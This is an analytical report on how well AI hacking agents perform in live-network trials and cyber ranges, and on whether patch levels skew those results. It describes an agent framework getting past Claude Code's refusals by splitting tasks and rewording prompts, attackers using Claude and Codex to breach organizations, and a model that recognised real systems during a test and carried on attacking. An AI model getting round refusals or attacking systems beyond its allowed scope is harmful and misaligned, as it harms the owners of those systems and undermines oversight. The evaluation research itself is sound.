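How the software around a model organized its work made a large difference on the live network. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. On Cybench, a set of small, self-contained hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9% with the same model, so puzzle scores would not have shown most of the gap.

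### The server that browsers wouldn't load

In a widely repeated example from the trial, ARTEMIS got into an outdated server that wouldn't load in the professionals' browsers. The weakness was a factory-set password, which a patch wouldn't have removed.

The device was an iDRAC, a small computer inside a Dell server that lets an administrator control the server from a distance. Six of the ten professionals found one with a modern web page that still accepted the default login. An older iDRAC on the network had the same weakness, but it offered only outdated encryption, so modern browsers wouldn't load its login page and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected with a command-line tool instead, told it to ignore the invalid certificate, and logged in. (The list of findings shows one professional reporting default credentials on an iDRAC6, an old model, so the network probably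 had more than one.)

ARTEMIS also missed an important finding because it worked from the command line. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser and passes on keystrokes and mouse clicks. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page. It looked up published flaws in TinyPilot and reported two minor configuration mistakes, but not the open remote control. In later trials with hints, it found the opening at two of five hint levels.

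The same limitation caused false alarms. ARTEMIS sometimes reported a successful login because the server had returned "200 OK", the standard code for a page that loaded properly, when the page was just the login form shown again after a failed attempt. Lin and colleagues expected agents that can use a graphical interface to overcome many of these problems. The models in the trial are now more than a year old.

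### How much did unpatched flaws matter?

Missing patches were a small part of what the testers found. The professionals submitted 69 valid findings, counting repeats by different people, and the titles of 11 (16%) mention outdated or unpatched software. Open access, default passwords and other careless settings were much more common. Of the three main ways in that Lin and colleagues list, only one, attacking outdated Dell OpenManage servers, depended on old software. The other two were database attacks through web forms and default or weak passwords.

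The third-ranked professional reported nine of the 11 outdated systems, including web servers, mail servers and Dell controllers, but exploited at most one of the nine and only verified the rest. This follows from the tester's total complexity score of 21.8 and the published difficulty of each finding.

ARTEMIS relied on missing patches even less. Of the better version's nine valid findings, one was outdated SSH (remote login) software on research servers, and another was a weakness in name servers that may also have had a published fix. Its score of 41.2 is consistent with exploiting the other seven findings and only verifying these two, but other combinations give the same total. The GPT-5 version reported no finding that was clearly a missing patch.

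The network had monthly scans and patching deadlines, so a neglected company network would probably have more old flaws that can still be exploited. The testers also had only ten hours and were not allowed to cause damage, which discourages using exploits that might crash a server. The trial shows that agents can get far in a real network without known exploits, but it doesn't measure how well they use such exploits.

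### The conditions side by side

None of these tests combined a live network with a security team trying to stop the attacker. At the university, IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Dashes in the table mark conditions not given in the results described above.

| Test | Software | Planted weaknesses | Starting access | Defenses | Result |
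|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | – | Yes | Inside the network | No defenders or defensive tools | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | – | Yes | Inside the network | No defenders or defensive tools | Mythos Preview 0, newer version 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Versions – | No | Inside, with more access than planned | Strong controls, no active defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed, GPT-5.6 Sol none |
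| Ten simulated networks | Known flaws | Yes | – | – | Nine of ten with Incalmo, none without |
| Equifax copy | A known, unpatched flaw | Yes, modeled on the real breach | A Kali Linux machine | – | Sonnet 4.5 took all the simulated personal data |
| University network | Mostly Unix, monthly scans, some outdated systems | No | Internet and VPN, student account for professionals | Normal controls, with flagged actions approved by staff | ARTEMIS second, behind one of ten professionals |

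These differences make it risky to compare success rates between rows. Zero Energy was designed to be harder than The Last Ones, but it also came with extra access that The Last Ones didn't provide. In the university trial, testers scored points for separate weaknesses and had no single goal such as full control, so second place can't be converted into a chance of taking over the network.

### Break-ins outside the laboratory

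Criminals' use of agents provides a different kind of evidence, because their targets are real and defenders are free to respond. The best example of agents exploiting known flaws is the PaperCut campaign, in which one operator's agents compromised 395 organizations.

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a working directory that investigators recovered from a machine on which someone had installed Claude and Codex agents and controlled them remotely. It held records of more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. The logs document breaches of at least 14 companies, and the agents did reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. Logs made during an attack are better evidence than a victim's later reconstruction, but the count of breached companies doesn't show how many attempts failed or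 how often the attacker got in through a missing patch.

The reported attack on Mexican government bodies is less certain. The security company Gambit found that someone had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer, voter and other records. According to HEAL Security, the attacker's prompts focused on unpatched web applications and weak logins. Claude wrote scripts to scan networks, attack databases through web forms, and try stolen passwords on outdated systems. Only the attacks on unpatched applications would involve known flaws, since the other methods can work on fully patched software.

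Several of the supposed victims deny the breach. gu-log's *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026) reports that the tax authority found no sign of one in its logs, the electoral institute found no unauthorized access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal systems were affected. A lack of traces doesn't rule out a breach, since an organization with outdated systems may also keep poor logs. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim that the attacker used Claude but doesn't confirm how much data left the government's systems. The 195 million in the title must refer to records rather than people, because Mexico has only about 130 million people.

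These cases are also relevant to AISI's decision to test with safeguards off. Claude at first refused the Mexican attacker but later complied, while OpenAI said its models had refused. In the university trial, Claude Code refused to take part, but ARTEMIS met no refusals from the same underlying model because it divided the work and worded the instructions differently. The PaperCut operator used an open-weight model, whose safeguards a user can remove. Safeguards may slow an attacker down or lead to a ban, but a test without them is closer to what a determined attacker can do than "safeguards off" suggests.

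Agents have also reached real systems by accident. SecurityBrief US describes evaluations in which a configuration mistake let three of Anthropic's models connect to the internet while they were supposed to be attacking a simulated target. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the systems as real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that they might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped after concluding that the system was real. Anthropic found no evidence that any model had deliberately tried to escape the test. It had run the evaluations without the monitoring that its public models have.

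## Do fully patched test networks understate what AI agents can do with public exploits?

Fully patched test networks probably understate what weaker and cheaper models can do with public exploits. The strongest models have little room to do better, because they already took over a well-secured range in every completed attempt. Both conclusions are judgments, since nobody seems to have published a test that varies only a network's patch level.

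### The claim as a weighted average

An AI agent's chance of taking over a network depends partly on how well the owner has patched it. Suppose an evaluator sorts real networks into groups by patch state, with group 0 fully patched. If pᵢ is the share of networks in group i and sᵢ is the agent's success rate against them, its success rate across all networks is:

S = p₀s₀ + p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

A fully patched range measures only s₀. Because the shares add up to 1, the amount by which it understates real success is:

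S − s₀ = p₁(s₁ − s₀) + p₂(s₂ − s₀) + …

A group adds much to this sum only if it is common and its missing patches make a large difference to the agent's success rate. The table below applies the formula to three models, using invented shares and success rates.

| Patch state | Share of networks | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully patched | 10% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
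| Some machines months behind | 70% | 5% | 35% | 100% |
| Neglected | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| All networks | 100% | 11.5% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Understatement | | 11.5 points | 22.5 points | 0 points |

The range would understate the middling model's success rate by the most percentage points. But the error for the weak model may matter more, because an evaluator would conclude that it can't take over a company network when it would succeed against about one in nine.

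Real weights are hard to find because most counts of unsupported Windows give the share of machines, not the share of networks with at least one such machine, and an attacker may need only one to get further into a network. The right weights also depend on whose risk the evaluator wants to estimate. A company that patches every machine should use s₀, not the average. A government estimating total harm should weight each group by how often attackers target its networks, which may differ from how common those networks are.

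A rougher estimate avoids the groups altogether. Let q be the chance that a known exploit works somewhere on the network, and h the chance that it gives the agent a step it couldn't manage otherwise. The understatement is then about:

(1 − s₀) × q × h

Perhaps a third to 70% of enterprise networks have an unpatched flaw with a public exploit that an attacker already inside could use. Nobody has measured how often such a flaw would let an AI agent succeed where it would otherwise fail. If it did so half the time, a model that succeeds 20% of the time on a fully patched network would gain between 13 and 28 percentage points. The true gain could be smaller, because networks with unpatched flaws probably also have weak passwords, and an agent that can log in doesn't need an exploit.

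### Why missing patches should help

An AI agent that finds an unpatched machine and working exploit code for one of its old flaws can skip some of the research that a well-secured target requires. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that went into experiments on services with strong security settings.

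AI models also seem to find older flaws easier to exploit. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The older flaws may be simpler, or the model may have seen their solutions in training. An attacker would benefit in either case, and neglected networks contain mostly old flaws. But the new version was built to be more discriminating, so its challenges may be harder for reasons unrelated to age.

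Unpatched systems may matter most for attackers with little skill. In an earlier study by the research organization RAND, participants using 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder hacking puzzles. RAND then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code with simple prompts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each puzzle in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. They conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They inferred this from the puzzles, since RAND didn't attack unpatched company networks.

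Attackers can also move on when a network is well patched. Someone who tried the weak model from the table on 20 randomly chosen networks would have a 91% chance (1 − 0.885²⁰) of taking over at least one, even though the model never succeeds against a fully patched network.

Weaker models matter because many attackers can't freely use the strongest ones. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who gets a refusal can switch to an open-weight model, as the operator in the PaperCut campaign did.

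Some models, however, are too weak to benefit from old flaws. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the small model alias2-mini on ranges with planted weaknesses. Dante, a practice network of 15 machines, contains 27 flags, hidden strings that prove an attacker got in. The small model captured one of them (about 4%), while an agent using a leading model captured 52%. On another set of ranges, the small model captured none. If a model fails at every patch level, a fully patched range doesn't understate what it can do, so the understatement should be largest for models of middling ability.

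### What the security agencies say

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has centered its warnings about AI on old weaknesses. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the danger comes from vulnerabilities that organizations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). In its own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

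Its advice after the Zero Energy result was to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had already listed regular security updates among basic security practices after its April test of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

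This advice makes sense whether or not the ranges understate the risk, because it doesn't depend on a comparison of patch levels. Officials hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws vendors were fixing.

### Few test networks are fully patched

The claim assumes that evaluators test agents on fully patched networks, but they often don't. Zorz reports that even Zero Energy had a patch baseline from before September 2026. The GPT-6.2 Astra test ran from November 10 to 13, according to Constantin, so the range lacked Microsoft's September and October updates, including whatever part of September's record 966 fixes applied to its software. Its patching was like that of a fairly well-run company two months behind on updates.

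AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. In that respect the network was easier to attack than a current Windows network with the feature on.

It is unclear whether the missing updates helped the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't download new exploits. They could still use the tools on their Kali Linux machine and whatever they remembered from training. In its account, AISI stresses original research rather than known exploits. The known advantage came from a router mistake, which let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network.

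Many other ranges are largely unpatched. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe conventional ranges as places where "services run unpatched" and nothing changes unless the attacker acts. In the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem explained that the institute's virtual machines let it run unpatched commercial software safely. Results from such ranges already include some of the advantage that old flaws give an attacker.

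A range with a planted attack route can even overstate success, because its designers ensured that at least one complete route exists. As a hypothetical example, if only 60% of real networks had such a route, an agent that completed it half the time would succeed on 30% of real networks, compared with 50% of its attempts on the range. However, a real network may have several routes where a range has one, and Zero Energy has no planted route.

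Full patching also doesn't make a range hard to attack. *NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes Horizon3.ai's test of its own NodeZero tool on a fully patched version of GOAD, a well-known practice range. NodeZero took complete control in just over 14 minutes by exploiting common mistakes in the Windows account system. Old flaws could hardly have made it more successful there. But most real networks probably contain fewer of those mistakes than a range built for practicing attacks on them.

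### Defenders may matter more than patches

Most ranges have no one trying to stop the attack, which makes success rates too high. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured this by running an AI attacker on the same ranges with and without AI defenders, which tightened security settings, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The most effective arrangement of defenders cut the share of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines. On a simulated military network, a defender reduced the number of machines taken over from all 16 to none. The defender was less effective on a simulated company network, where the attacker progressed a third as fast and took over 45% fewer machines than it did without a defender.

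Few companies have defenders like these. In one arrangement, a single defending agent fully controlled every machine on the network, and the attacker had only an hour on the 6- and 30-machine networks. Several of the researchers work for security companies, including the one that supplied the company and military ranges. Even so, a drop from 100% to zero is larger than any plausible effect of patching.

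Leaving old flaws out of a test network lowers an agent's success rate, while leaving out defenders raises it, so the two errors could cancel out. If defenders stopped half of all attacks in every group of networks, the middling model's real success rate would fall from 42.5% to 21.3%, close to the 20% it would score on the fully patched range without defenders.

But the networks with the most missing patches probably have the fewest people watching them. If defenders stopped half the attacks everywhere except on neglected networks, the model would succeed 29.3% of the time, and the range would still understate its success rate by about nine percentage points.

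### Clutter, stolen passwords and unreliable exploits

Zero Energy is small, has no real users or cloud systems, and lacks the old equipment that accumulates in a company. Thesis9 notes that a larger network has more ways in but also gives the attacker more to search. Ghanem similarly noted that simple hacking puzzles rarely contain convincing false leads or require much exploration. An agent could waste hours on a forgotten server that doesn't help it get further, so adding unpatched machines to a range might occasionally lower the agent's success rate.

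Agents also often get in without exploiting anything. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Patching wouldn't have prevented this. But agents that found a password had no reason to try an exploit, so these cases are weak evidence of what agents would do in networks with secure credentials.

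Public exploits are unreliable too. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 reports with proof-of-concept code or instructions and found that 78.9% of CVEs had no such report. In a sample of 150 vulnerabilities that did have one, experienced participants could reproduce only 42 (28%) by following the published reports.

With extra work, the participants reproduced another 76, for a total of 118 (78.7%). They reproduced 27 of these by combining several reports on the same flaw. For the other 49 they used a language model, which filled in missing details for 37, diagnosed errors for nine and rewrote the exploit for three. One of the rewritten exploits attacks a 2017 flaw in Samba, a file-sharing program. The original no longer ran on modern systems because it conflicted with other software, so ChatGPT-4o rewrote it as a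 separate script that worked.

The final failure count overstates the difficulty an attacker would face. Nobody could reproduce 32 of the flaws, but in 22 of those cases the participants couldn't set up the vulnerable software, often because it was no longer available. An attacker doesn't have to set it up, since the target is already running it. Excluding those 22, the participants reproduced 118 of 128 flaws (92%).

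Success in this study only means that the exploit triggered the flaw on a machine without defenses. On a live server, triggering the flaw may just cause a crash, especially if the server's version differs slightly from the one the exploit's author used. A crash can block that way in and alert the owner. Today's agents are much better at adapting exploits than ChatGPT-4o was, so failure rates from 2025 probably overstate how often they would fail. However, they can't always test an exploit on a copy of the server first.

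A flaw may also be harmless in the system where it is found. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study, describes how the UK government used AI models to search its own public code. The search produced 407 findings for £13,000, but compensating controls already covered some of them. The case study concludes that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

### What patch level can change once a model always succeeds

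If an agent's success rate on the fully patched network (s₀) is 100%, no other patch state can raise it, so the patched test can't understate it. GPT-6.2 Astra's measured rate on Zero Energy is close to 100%, but its true rate could be as low as 78%, so another patch state could raise it by at most 22 points.

The ceiling applies to one model on one range. AISI reported in the spring that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which left plenty of room for improvement. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. It might also have succeeded if some of the software had been patched less recently.

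Even the strongest models still fail many attack tasks on some kinds of target. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. Those challenges involve finding new flaws. If the target ran an older version of the same software with a public exploit, the model might not need to find a new flaw, so patch level could still make a large difference to its success against a single well-protected server.

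Even when an agent's success rate is already at its ceiling, old flaws can make attacks cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy, a budget of $10,000 would pay for about 59 attacks. If a missing patch cut the cost to $10 (an invented figure), the same budget would pay for 1,000. At the same success rate, the attacker could then take over far more networks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts changes of this kind, with AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency.

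Public exploits could either increase or reduce an attack's noise, meaning the traces that might alert a defender. A public exploit can shorten an attack from hours to minutes, which gives defenders less time to respond. But security products are more likely to recognize a well-known exploit than a technique the agent has just invented, so an agent on a monitored network might do better to ignore an unpatched machine.

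### The missing experiment

The closest tests don't isolate the effect of patching. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders, whose changes to the machines' settings would make any effect of patching hard to separate. ExploitBench's two versions differ in the age of the flaws, but they also contain different challenges, and both test exploits one at a time. Sunkavally ran NodeZero on fully patched machines in the GOAD test, but didn't run it on an unpatched copy for comparison.

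A direct experiment would copy one range at several patch levels:

- fully patched on the day of the test
- two months behind, as Zero Energy was
- typical, with missing patches drawn from data on real fleets
- neglected, with a few unsupported machines as well

Removing patches at random would not give a realistic network with a typical level of patching, because missing patches cluster on the same machines and routers go without them for longer than laptops. It also matters which machines are unpatched, since a server that stores administrators' passwords is much more useful to an attacker than an isolated PC. The experimenters should therefore generate several versions of this network, varying which machines lack patches.

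Passwords, settings and security software should stay the same throughout the comparison. This is easy when the only change is removing updates from one version of Windows. Replacing Windows 11 with Windows 10 also changes default settings and built-in protections, and some security software may not run on very old versions. Testing missing updates separately from older versions of Windows would show which of the two makes the difference.

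The test should cover at least three models, including one of the strongest, one of middling ability and a small open-weight one. Each should run with and without a library of public exploits. Models have memorized some exploits from training, so the test network should also contain flaws disclosed after their training ended. Every run should include a security team or AI defender working under the same rules, because a test without one couldn't measure how noisy the agents are.

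Four patch levels, three models and two kinds of access make 24 combinations. Ten runs of each would cost about $40,000 in model use at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, but would reliably detect only very large differences. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 42.5% one takes about 65 runs of each combination, or 1,560 in total, which would cost about $260,000. Recording how far each run got and how much it cost would provide more information than recording success alone, and might allow fewer runs.

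At 15.4 hours per run, 50 copies of the range could finish all 1,560 runs in about 20 days. SpecterOps, which helped build Zero Energy, advertises custom ranges that can run in many copies at once (*Cyber Ranges for AI*). Building a realistic network is harder than running many copies of it. Ghanem says good replicas of real systems are rare because the people who could build them are busy protecting the real systems.

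AISI already plans a similar comparison of starting points. Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one with a foothold inside. AISI could also vary the patch level.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Meaning for risk estimates |
|---|---|
| Every model succeeds more often as patches get older | Success rates from well-patched ranges are too low, and the weighted average can correct them |
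| Only the weaker models succeed more often | Estimates for the strongest models stand, but many more people can carry out such attacks |
| Success rates stay the same but costs fall | Each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can afford more of them |
| Older patches help only when the model has public exploits | Tests without internet access or an exploit library understate the risk |
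| Older patches help only when nobody is defending | Estimates should rise mainly for unmonitored networks |
| Nothing changes | Passwords and settings matter more than patches, and a well-patched range is a fair substitute for an ordinary network |

Several of these could be true at once. The strongest model might only get cheaper to use while a small model starts to succeed, and an evaluator would then need a separate correction for each model.

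Finding no change would be convincing only if the agents could reach the unpatched machines and the exploits worked on them. The experimenters could check this by running each exploit by hand before the test. Otherwise they might conclude that patching doesn't matter, even though the agents never had a chance to use an old flaw.
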